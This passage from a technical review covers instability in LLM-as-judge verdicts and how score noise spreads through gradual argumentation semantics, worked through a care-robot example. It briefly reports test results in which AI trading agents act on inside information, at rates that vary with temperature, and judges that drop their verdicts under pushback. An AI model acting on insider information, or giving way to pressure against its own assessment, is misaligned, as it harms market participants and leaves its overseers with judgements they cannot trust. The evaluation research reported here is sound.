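Most of the published evidence concerns changes in verdicts, not scores. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer was safe or whether a machine had written a text. The researchers compared the first verdict with those given under three conditions that add no information: repeating the request ten times unchanged, repeating it ten times with a different string of 64 random characters in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message), and reversing the order of two opposing arguments.

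| Model | Identical repeats | Random strings | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% |

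The runs with random strings also contain ordinary run noise, so only the difference between the first two columns reflects the strings. That difference averages about 2 percentage points (6.8% against 4.9%), so most of the changes would have happened without the strings. For Grok-4.1 Reasoning, the strings made practically no difference.

The absolute levels are harder to interpret. *Jagged Judges* describes the repeat rate in one place as the share of repeats that differ from the reference, and in another as any change across the ten repeats. The second definition would make the finding much milder. The researchers also deliberately picked borderline items, which probably raises the rates. They set the temperature to zero only for models that accept the setting, so some of the noise may come from ordinary random sampling.

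Stability varied as much across tasks as across models. On identical repeats, yes-or-no verdicts about whether a political answer hedged changed 0.1% of the time, while verdicts on one of the safety datasets changed 9.0% of the time. On five-point scales, the researchers generally ignored moves of less than two points, so a judge that went from 4 to 3 was treated as stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same move would take a base score from 0.75 to 0.50, which could easily reverse an argumentation verdict.

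A model whose verdicts are stable across repeated runs can still change them when someone disagrees. Claude 4.6 Opus had the lowest rates of change in the table on identical repeats, but it abandoned 44% of its verdicts under sustained pushback. *Jagged Judges* also compared ways to predict which items' verdicts would change under pushback. Disagreement among the nine models' first verdicts was a better predictor than one model's inconsistency over repeats, with average correlations of 0.59 and 0.42. One run from each of several models may therefore be more useful than many runs of one model for finding fragile cases on a small budget.

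Ayyagari tested the common assumption that a fixed model version and a temperature of zero make a judge reproducible. Four models judged stored answers from ten models, two of which were also judges, and each judgement ran ten times. On the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval benchmarks, the judge chose between an answer and a fixed baseline answer. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a flip meant a change in which of two answers scored higher, including a change to or from a tie.

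| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Mean score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |

These flip rates are the share of pairs of runs that disagree, a stricter measure than comparing each run with a reference verdict. If ten runs split 7 to 3, 21 of the 45 pairs disagree (47%), but only 30% of the runs differ from the majority.

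On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 flipped its verdicts about forty times as often as Haiku 4.5. Ayyagari did not switch caching off, so stored answers may explain part of Haiku's low rate, and all the rates are lower bounds. All four judges ran on a single cloud platform, which might suit some models better than others. Even so, a designer can't apply one model's noise figure to another.

The MT-Bench results are the closest to argumentation, because the judge scores each answer separately and the comparison comes afterwards. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, about one in seven pairs of runs differed in which of two answers scored higher. Gemini's mean scores were almost two points above Sonnet 4.6's, which would not matter if the gap were the same for every answer. But judges also disagreed about order. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite ways, although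 some of this may come from answers that a length limit had cut off.

An average flip rate does not show how unevenly the noise is spread across comparisons. Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard was 5%, but its verdict never changed in 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, and the verdicts split 7 to 3 or closer in half of these comparisons.

This noise mostly averages out over a whole benchmark. Gemini's top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. The care robot decides one case at a time, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

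### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next word, so it would produce the same text every time if the probabilities were exactly the same. Ayyagari lists three hypotheses from earlier work about why the probabilities may vary, but the experiments did not test them.

The first cause of variation is rounding. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A provider processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

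Another reason is that many large models contain subnetworks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. The other requests in the batch can affect which experts process a word. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware, which may round numbers differently.

The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only when two words are almost equally probable. But once one word changes, the model generates everything after it from different text. A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score therefore has many chances to arrive at a different score. This may partly explain why Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed its verdict nearly four times as often as plain Grok-4.1, though *Jagged Judges* did not investigate the cause.

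Libert and colleagues tested the effect of temperature with a scenario in which an AI trading agent can profit from inside information. They ran each of seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs and Qwen3 235B in 1.7%. Both models' output therefore varied between runs even at temperature zero, since identical output would have given a rate of either 0% or 100%.

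They also repeated the batches of 300 runs six times. The share of illegal trades varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches. Lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation, which contradicts the belief that setting it to zero makes an evaluation repeatable. Much of the variation could be sampling error, since at a true rate of 50%, chance alone would typically spread six such batches over about 7 points. The variation is therefore weak evidence of further instability between sessions.

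Temperature also changed how some models typically behaved. DeepSeek's rate of illegal trading rose from 5.3% at a temperature of zero to 53.3% at 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise may therefore also change the verdict.

A low temperature can also make a score look more certain than it is. Suppose the model has a 51% probability of answering "70" and a 49% probability of answering "60". At temperature zero it will return 70 almost every time, and the output won't show that 60 was nearly as likely. The designer should measure noise at the temperature the system will use, and again at a higher one to find near ties like this.

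### Rewording a moral dilemma

Changing a request's wording is a harder test than repeating it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged each dilemma at a temperature of 0.4. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the majority verdict from three runs as the reference.

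Another model was then told to edit the dilemmas in eleven ways while leaving the moral conflict intact. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited texts and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried three changes to the prompt on 100 unedited dilemmas.

| Change | Share of verdicts that flipped | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not unanimous) | | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |
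| Surface edits | Trivial detail changed 6.9%, sentence removed 7.9%, irrelevant sentence added 8.1% | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Persuasion against the narrator | Self-criticism 10.5%, others' disapproval 11.6%, admission of a pattern 12.1% | 10.8% for all six persuasion edits | 10.0–12.1% for all six |
| Persuasion for the narrator | Others' approval 9.1%, other person's bad record 10.6%, self-justification 11.0% | | |
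| Point of view | First person without the forum's language 21.3%, third person 27.3% | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Explanation before the verdict | | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions or labels | | 55.0% | 47–69% |

Surface edits seem to have a small effect of their own on verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the edits do little beyond the existing noise, because the 7.5% rate with edits is below the 8.3% rate without them. But the 8.3% counts dilemmas where any of three runs disagreed, whereas the 7.5% counts cases where one new verdict differed from the majority. A single fresh run on an unedited dilemma would probably differ from the majority in only about 3% to 6% of cases. For GPT-4.1, the effect is clear even from the published figures, which are 7.3% with surface edits and 3.9% without any edit.

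The persuasion edits are less useful as a test of stability because some of them add evidence. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a reason to judge the narrator more harshly. Other effects are harder to justify. In one dilemma, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, although the events were the same.

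Retelling a dilemma in the third person flipped more than a quarter of the verdicts, though it should matter even less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that such a rewrite can subtly alter how responsible or deliberate a person seems. That might justify a few of the changes, but it is hard to believe that it justifies all of them. Across all the edits, about 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was blamed at all, rather than just moving the verdict between neighbouring labels.

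The prompt changes are the most relevant to someone who scores stored arguments. Asking for the explanation first, or moving the same instructions to the system prompt, changed more than a fifth of the verdicts on identical dilemmas. The last row somewhat overstates the problem. Without labels, the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to sort into categories, and two human annotators agreed on those categories only 66% of the time. The first two changes need no such sorting. A developer might also make either of them while tidying up code, without thinking of it as a change to the system's moral judgement.

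Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four models designed to reason at length before answering still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

Libert and colleagues found even larger effects of wording when models had to decide whether to act. In their main experiment, nine models faced three dilemmas, such as whether to intervene in a chemical leak before getting legal approval. Each dilemma came in five full paraphrases and at five levels of severity, with 100 runs of every combination. At one level of severity, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates of action under two paraphrases differed by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. These are each model's largest gaps, so they don't describe the effect of a typical paraphrase, but with 100 runs per combination, chance can't explain gaps of this size.

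They also changed one feature at a time in the insider-trading scenario. Replacing the name of the traded stock had a small effect, changing the company's name a moderate one, and rewording the messages a strong one. With Llama 3.3 70B, some company names led to no illegal trades, while others led to illegal trades in up to 88.7% of runs. Testing only paraphrases that leave all names unchanged could miss this kind of effect.

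### Steady and unsteady models

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on single arguments from an online forum. The models judged whether each argument would change the original poster's mind. At a temperature of 0.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer in all three runs for 94.5% of the arguments, while MiniMax-M2.5 did so for only 58.5%. A system built on MiniMax would need far more repeats than one built on Gemini to reach the same confidence in its results.

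GPT-4o mini was the most consistent of the eight models across runs but agreed least with the posters themselves, at barely above chance, so consistency did not imply better judgement. Models agreed with each other much less than with themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models scored between 0.19 and 0.55, while most models scored above 0.8 across their own runs. For arguments like these, the choice of model is therefore likely to matter more than random variation between runs.

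Choi and colleagues studied numerical ratings of texts and images at temperature zero. If ratings drop after a change of prompt, the judge may have become stricter or may be assessing the items differently. To separate the two, they used a model from educational testing. This statistical model gives each item an underlying quality that stays the same across prompts, and each version of the prompt its own thresholds for awarding a 2, a 3 and so on.

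The measure of inconsistency between prompts should stay below 0.10. When judging the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.06 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.60, although the prompts differed only in typos, line breaks and synonyms. No model met the standard on every criterion, so a judge that handles rewording well on one criterion still needs testing on the others. More detailed instructions often helped, so a designer can try them before replacing the model.

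### From changed verdicts to changed scores

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Libert and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues measured verdicts or choices. *Jagged Judges* also used five-point ratings, but ignored small changes in them. Choi and colleagues, and Ayyagari in the MT-Bench part of the study, measured numerical scores, but for answers, summaries and images rather than arguments.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reports ten models' ratings of the strength of political arguments on a scale from 1 to 7, with at least 44 responses planned for each experimental condition. But its comparisons with human raters use the average for each condition, which smooths out the variation that matters here.

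The flip rate depends on the gap between scores as well as their noise, so it can't be used alone to measure noise. Suppose the gap between a supporter and an attacker is normally distributed across runs, with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of runs in which the weaker argument scores higher depends only on the ratio m/s. It is about 16% when m equals s, and about 2% when m is twice s. A flip rate of 16% would mean a standard deviation of 0.10 with the robot's original gap of 0.10, but four times as much with a gap of 0.40. A flip rate of zero may come from precise scores or from very noisy ones that are far apart.

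Some conclusions about verdicts also apply to scores. A designer should expect noise even with every setting fixed, large differences between models, and a few cases that are much less stable than the rest. A designer can also reasonably expect changing the prompt's layout to matter at least as much as rerunning the same prompt. The percentages do not carry over, because a model that gives a verdict directly both assesses the considerations and weighs them against each other, whereas an argumentation system leaves the weighing to a formula. That might make the system's verdicts more or less stable, depending on how close the arguments are.

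In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, the small prompted model scored factual arguments, and its scores typically varied by about 0.11 across paraphrases. The care robot's model could well do better. If it did not, the typical error in each score would be larger than the danger argument's lead of 0.10.

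## Gradual semantics: how score noise reaches the verdict

If a model's scores vary by about 0.1 between runs, the effect on the verdict depends on the semantics. Some gradual semantics shrink a change in a score considerably before it reaches the root claim, but the arithmetic shows that their verdicts are often no steadier.

### Three formulas in two steps

*Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) showed that the gradual semantics in the literature all work in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into a single number. An influence function then uses this number to raise or lower the argument's base score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives both functions for three common semantics, namely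 DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and Euler-based.

In the table, w is the argument's base score, s₁, s₂, … are its supporters' strengths, and a₁, a₂, … are its attackers' strengths. The combined number g is the net support.

| Semantics | Net support g | Final strength if g ≥ 0 | Final strength if g < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… | w + (1 − w)g | w + wg |
| Quadratic energy | (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …) | w + (1 − w)h, with h = g²/(1 + g²) | w − wh |
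| Euler-based | (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …) | 1 − (1 − w²)/(1 + w·eᵍ) | the same formula |

If an argument has no attackers or no supporters, the missing product counts as 1 and the missing sum as 0.

DF-QuAD treats each supporter as removing a share of the remaining doubt. Supporters at 0.8 and 0.5 leave 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of it, so together they count as 0.9. The other two semantics add the strengths, so the same supporters count as 1.3.

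The influence functions differ too. DF-QuAD moves the base score in proportion to the net support, and a net support of 1 raises it to 1. Quadratic energy squares the net support, so a value of 0.1 moves the score only 1% of the distance to 1. A value of 1 moves it half the distance. The Euler-based semantics changes the score moderately when the net support is small but limits large changes, and it never lowers an argument's score below the square of its base score.

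### The care robot under all three semantics

With one supporter and one attacker, all three semantics compute the same net support, s − a. The care robot's root claim starts at 0.5, and its two scoring runs give the following results.

| Semantics | First run (0.70 for, 0.60 against) | Second run (0.65 for, 0.70 against) | Range of 95% of noisy runs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.41–0.69 | 24% |
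| Quadratic energy | 0.505 | 0.499 | 0.48–0.56 | 24% |
| Euler-based | 0.517 | 0.492 | 0.47–0.57 | 24% |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that each argument's score varies independently around its first-run value, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. The danger argument's lead of 0.10 is 0.71 standard deviations, so the confidentiality argument scores higher in about 24% of runs.

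The flip rates are identical because each verdict depends only on which of the two scores is larger. All three semantics keep an argument's base score when its attackers and supporters are equally strong, a principle that Kampik and colleagues call balance. All three also raise the final strength when net support rises. When the root starts exactly at the cut-off, the verdict is therefore "yes" if net support is positive and "no" if it is negative. The influence function affects only how far the root lands from 0.5.

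Quadratic energy keeps the final strength within a much narrower range than DF-QuAD does, but it shrinks the margin as well as the noise. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) describes a variant of DF-QuAD that also shrinks both, by dividing the net support by a constant before moving the base score. With a constant of 10, the robot's final strength falls from 0.55 to 0.505 and every fluctuation is ten times smaller, but the flip rate is still 24%.

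Some systems skip the influence function. The judge in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* adds up the scores in favour of one option, subtracts those in favour of the other, and decides by the sign of the result. With a root at 0.5 and a single layer of arguments, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics give the same verdict as this sum, except in ties. Replacing the sum with either of them therefore changes the displayed number but does not make the verdict more stable.

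Damping does matter when the cut-off differs from the root's starting point. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* labels a claim true at a final strength of 2/3 or more, false at 1/3 or less, and uncertain in between. If the claim starts at 0.5, a supporter must be stronger than the opposing attacker by 0.33 for a "true" label under DF-QuAD, by 0.71 under quadratic energy and by 0.92 under the Euler-based semantics. A single attacker can never make the claim "false" under the Euler-based semantics, because the gap would have to be 1.39 and strengths cannot exceed 1. Anyone who changes the semantics of such a system should therefore reset its thresholds too. Otherwise many clear verdicts will become "uncertain", and the system may look more stable only because it decides less often.

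### How much a single score moves the root

For larger frameworks, it helps to know how strongly the root's final strength responds to each score. Under DF-QuAD, this is easy to derive. Suppose the supporters are ahead, so the final strength is

w + (1 − w) × [(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…].

Now raise the strength of one supporter, s₁, by a small amount δ and hold everything else fixed. The factor (1 − s₁) falls by δ, so the supporters' product falls by δ times the product of the remaining factors. Net support rises by the same amount, and the final strength rises by (1 − w) times that. The sensitivity to s₁ is therefore

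(1 − w) × (1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

For an attacker, the product runs over the other attackers and the sign is negative. If the attackers' combined strength exceeds the supporters', w replaces (1 − w).

With a root at 0.5, a lone supporter has a sensitivity of 0.5. A second supporter at 0.8 lowers this to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and two others at 0.8 lower it to 0.02. If another supporter has a strength of 1, the sensitivity is zero. DF-QuAD thus suppresses both noise and real differences between arguments on a crowded side.

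Under quadratic energy, every supporter and attacker has the same sensitivity, apart from the sign, however strong the others on its side are individually. For net support g, the size of this sensitivity is 2|g|/(1 + g²)², multiplied by (1 − w) or w. It is zero when the two sides are exactly balanced and greatest when |g| is about 0.58.

The flat stretch around zero can mislead a designer who estimates flip rates from sensitivities. In the robot's first run, quadratic energy has a sensitivity of about 0.098, which implies a standard deviation of 0.014 in the final strength. The margin of 0.005 is then 0.36 standard deviations, which gives a predicted flip rate of 36%, but the true rate is 24%. The estimate is too high because the curve gets flatter between the current value and the cut-off. It is safer to work out the net support at which the verdict flips and estimate how often noise pushes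 the net support past that point.

The relation weights that Han and colleagues use also affect sensitivity. Multiplying an argument's strength by a weight of 0.8 before aggregation cuts sensitivity to that strength by a fifth, but the weight is noisy too. An argument with a strength of 0.7 and a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.56. If both numbers vary independently by 0.1, the contribution typically varies by about 0.106, slightly more than the 0.1 for an unweighted score.

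### Why deeper arguments usually count for less

A deeper argument can only affect the root through the arguments between them, so the root's sensitivity to it is the product of the sensitivities along the chain. Under DF-QuAD, none of these factors can exceed 1, and most are well below it.

Suppose the objection "the pills he skips are only vitamins" scores 0.20 and attacks the danger argument, which has a base score of 0.70. DF-QuAD lowers the danger argument to 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The confidentiality argument is now ahead by 0.04, and the root's final score is 0.48. The root's sensitivity to the confidentiality score is 0.5, and its sensitivity to the vitamins score is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, so the same amount of noise in the vitamins score moves the root less. For an argument one step further down the chain, the sensitivity would be multiplied by another factor.

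Deeper arguments are also more numerous. In the seven-argument version of the ArgLLM, two arguments bear directly on the claim and four bear on those two. If all the scores are 0.5, each upper argument has a sensitivity of 0.5 and each lower one 0.25. If the noise in each score is equal and independent, the lower layer adds half as much variance as the upper one, which raises the typical variation of the claim's final strength by about 22%. This added variation is a modest drawback if the second layer contains good objections.

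A small change deep in the framework can also decide a close case. Under DF-QuAD, the vitamins objection reverses the robot's verdict when its score exceeds 0.14, because the danger argument then falls below 0.60. The objection's score would have to exceed 0.41 under quadratic energy and 0.93 under the Euler-based semantics.

The choice of semantics matters here because the danger argument starts at 0.70 and must fall below 0.60 to change the verdict, and the influence function determines how far an attacker can lower it. But the stability of the Euler-based semantics has a drawback. Even if the model assigns 90% confidence to the claim that the pills are only vitamins, the danger argument keeps a strength of 0.603 and the robot still tells the daughter, which most people would probably call a mistake.

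### Lipschitz constants as worst-case limits

Sensitivities describe the effect of small changes from one starting point. Potyka gives Lipschitz constants, which limit the effect of changes from any starting point. A function has a Lipschitz constant λ if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than λ times that amount.

For both ways of combining arguments, the constant is the number of attackers and supporters. The constant for the influence function depends on the semantics. Multiplying the two gives a limit on how far the final strength can move when the argument's own base score is fixed and no attacker or supporter changes by more than a given amount. For the care robot, with two arguments and a root at 0.5, the limits are as follows.

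| Semantics | Constant of the influence function | Combined constant | Limit if both scores move by up to 0.1 | Largest actual change from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | the larger of w and 1 − w | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic energy | twice the larger of w and 1 − w | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Euler-based | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

DF-QuAD reaches its limit when one score rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1. Quadratic energy stays far below its limit because Potyka's proof bounds the slope of h by 2, while the steepest slope is about 0.65. Ranking the semantics by their published constants would therefore suggest that quadratic energy amplifies noise the most, although it moves much less than DF-QuAD in this example.

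The constants can still prove that a verdict is safe. If the danger argument scored 0.90 and the confidentiality argument 0.30, DF-QuAD would put the root at 0.80, a margin of 0.30. Score changes of up to 0.1 can't move the root by more than 0.10, so they can't flip the verdict. Quadratic energy would put the root at 0.632, a margin of 0.132. That is smaller than the published limit of 0.20, so the same test fails. Yet the verdict is just as safe, because score changes would have to reach 0.30 before the confidentiality argument could match the danger argument. With the steepest slope of 0.65 in place of 2, the limit is 0.065 and the test succeeds, so a failed test may only mean that the limit is too loose.

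Potyka used these constants mainly for frameworks with cycles, where arguments affect each other in a loop and their strengths have to be recalculated repeatedly. If the combined constant of every argument is below 1, the calculation always settles on a single result. A tree, like those the ArgLLM produces, needs only one pass. But the constants also multiply along a chain, so a designer can use them to limit the effect of a deep argument.

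Potyka also shows that small constants limit how far evidence can move an argument's strength. Potyka calls a semantics open-minded if enough evidence can move that strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The Euler-based semantics has the smallest constant and isn't open-minded. Under it, an argument that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.86 when one attacker of strength 0.9 appears, and it never falls below 0.81 however many more appear. Under quadratic energy, one such attacker lowers it to about 0.50 and ten lower it to about 0.01.

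### When the root leans one way

The influence function affects the verdict much more when the root's base score isn't at the cut-off. For example, if a root claim has a base score of 0.6, a supporter at 0.5 and an attacker at 0.8, the attacker leads by 0.3. DF-QuAD gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is a "no". Quadratic energy gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.09/1.09) = 0.55 and the Euler-based semantics gives 0.557, which are both "yes".

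Setting each formula equal to 0.5 shows how large a lead the attackers need to overturn the root.

| Root's base score | DF-QuAD: 1 − 1/(2w) | Quadratic energy: √(2w − 1) | Euler-based: ln(w/(1 − 2w²)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 3.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.77 | impossible |

If the root starts at 0.6, a lead of 0.3 for the attackers changes the verdict under DF-QuAD but not under the other two semantics. If it starts at 0.7, at least four attackers are needed to change the verdict under the Euler-based semantics, and above about 0.71 no number of attackers can change it.

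Quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics protect the verdict from noise in the arguments' scores, but not from noise in the root's score. The next table gives flip rates for this example, measured against each semantics' own noise-free verdict and assuming independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Where the noise is | DF-QuAD ("no") | Quadratic energy ("yes") | Euler-based ("yes") |
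|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter and attacker only | 17% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| Root only | 13% | 29% | 29% |
| All three | 23% | 34% | 29% |

When only the arguments' scores are noisy, the Euler-based verdict almost never changes. When only the root's score is noisy, the quadratic energy and Euler-based verdicts flip more than twice as often as the DF-QuAD verdict. They flip if the root's score falls from 0.60 to just below 0.55, while the DF-QuAD verdict flips only if it rises above 0.71. When all three scores are noisy, DF-QuAD gives the most stable verdict.

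These rates are specific to this example, and other scores would change the order. With a weaker attacker, for instance, DF-QuAD's score could fall right at its cut-off. But a semantics that responds less to the arguments necessarily relies more on the base score, so evaluating it requires knowing how noisy that score is.

DF-QuAD's verdict can also depend heavily on the root's base score. In the debate that Han and colleagues examined, a decision model gave the root a base score of 0.385, and the root finished at 0.526. If the model had given 0.35 instead, and nothing else had changed, the root would have finished just below 0.5 and the system would have given the wrong answer.

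### Several arguments on each side

How a semantics combines arguments matters when a side has more than one. Suppose three supporters at 0.8 and three attackers at 0.7 act on a root that starts at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters combine to 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and the attackers to 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. Net support is only 0.019, so the root finishes at 0.5095. Quadratic energy adds the strengths on each side, so net support is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 and the root finishes at 0.541. The Euler-based semantics gives 0.552.

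The margin under DF-QuAD is less than a quarter of the one under quadratic energy, so its verdict looks far more fragile. But the product rule shrinks the noise along with the margin. Each supporter's score affects the net support with a factor of 0.2² = 0.04, and each attacker's with a factor of 0.3² = 0.09. If all six scores have independent noise of 0.1, the net support typically varies by

0.1 × √(3 × 0.04² + 3 × 0.09²) ≈ 0.017.

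The net support of 0.019 is 1.11 times the typical variation, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 13%. For the two semantics that use sums, the typical variation is 0.1 × √6 ≈ 0.245. The net support of 0.3 is 1.22 times that, which gives a flip rate of about 11%.

The figure for DF-QuAD is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the effect of changing a score is proportional to the size of the change. Allowing for the curvature of the product lowers the figure to roughly 12%, so there is hardly any difference between the semantics. The small margin under DF-QuAD comes from its scale and is little evidence of how stable the verdict is. A rule such as "send every verdict with a margin below 0.02 to a human" would therefore flag this case under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy.

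A single very high score can flip DF-QuAD's verdict without flipping the sum rule's. If one attacker rises from 0.70 to 0.92 and everything else stays the same, DF-QuAD switches to "no", while net support under the sum rule is still positive at 0.08. If a model gives one attacker a score of exactly 1, DF-QuAD returns "no" however strong the supporters are, unless one of them also scores 1. With the other scores in this example unchanged, the sum rule would only reach a tie. DF-QuAD is therefore riskier with a model that occasionally gives an unjustified score of 1.

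The two rules can also differ in stability when the sides have different numbers of arguments. In the earlier example of two supporters at 0.5 against one attacker at 0.8, noise of 0.1 in every argument flips DF-QuAD's "no" in about 34% of runs and quadratic energy's "yes" in about 12%. DF-QuAD combines the two supporters into a strength of 0.75, close to the attacker's 0.80, whereas quadratic energy adds them to get 1.0. The amount a second supporter adds under each rule determines the gap between the sides, and therefore the verdict's stability.

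### The feeding robot

*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) compares the same three semantics on a robot that feeds a person who can't eat independently. The robot must choose between a slow and a fast pace. Six arguments bear on the choice, including that eating slowly is boring, that it takes time away from a visiting niece, and that eating quickly carries a small risk of dysphagia (difficulty swallowing). Both options start at 0.5, and the robot picks the one with the higher final strength.

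In their method, the user ranks the arguments instead of giving them numbers, and can say that one matters much more than another. A function then turns the ranking into base scores. The designer chooses the highest and lowest scores and how many times wider a "much more" gap is than an ordinary one. For instance, with limits of 0.8 and 0.2 and a ratio of 3, two safety arguments in first place get 0.8, two relaxation arguments that matter much less get 0.35, and two enjoyment arguments just behind them get 0.2.

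Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of rankings and design choices and recorded which pace each semantics selected. When the highest and lowest scores were equally far from 0.5, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics selected the same pace 98% of the time. DF-QuAD agreed with quadratic energy 85% of the time and with the Euler-based semantics 84% of the time. Without this restriction, the three figures were 96%, 81% and 81%.

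This pattern fits the formulas. Quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics both add strengths, and both options start at the same base score. With a single layer of arguments, the two semantics would always yield the same choice of pace, so the few cases where they differ must involve arguments that have attackers or supporters of their own. DF-QuAD combines arguments by a different rule, so its result can differ from theirs in more cases. The rankings were random, though, so the figures don't show how often the semantics would differ on real patients' preferences.

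The gap between the two options again depends on the scale. When all six arguments score 0.5, the fast pace beats the slow pace under every semantics, but the result looks decisive under DF-QuAD (0.63 to 0.44) and nearly tied under quadratic energy (0.505 to 0.50).

Based on these results and the shapes of the formulas, Civit and colleagues consider DF-QuAD suited to safety-critical settings where the most important arguments should decide, but warn that its strong reactions may make it less robust when preferences are uncertain or noisy. They recommend quadratic energy as a compromise between responsiveness and stability, and the Euler-based semantics when users regard some arguments as non-negotiable.

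The care robot is a counterexample to the advice about noise if "robust" means that the verdict stays the same, because its verdict flips in 24% of runs under all three semantics. Civit and colleagues measured agreement between semantics and did not test noisy scores, so their experiment doesn't contradict this result. Their advice is right about the final strengths, which move more under DF-QuAD. That matters to anyone who shows users the strength or compares it with a threshold far from 0.5.

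The advice also partly holds in larger frameworks. DF-QuAD was more sensitive to the single extreme attacker and to the objection about the vitamins, but it was the steadiest of the three when the noise was in the root's score. Choosing quadratic energy because the scores are noisy is therefore reasonable only if the designer has checked where the noise is and how the arguments are arranged.

Civit and colleagues also report that a narrower range of base scores makes outcomes less decisive but more stable. The effect on stability also depends on the source of the noise. In a framework with one supporter and one attacker, the preferred argument wins whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.55 and 0.45, so a change in the user's ranking changes the verdict with either range. If the noise enters the scores directly, the narrower range makes the verdict less stable, because the same fluctuation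 is larger relative to the gap between the scores.

### Semantics that give opposite results

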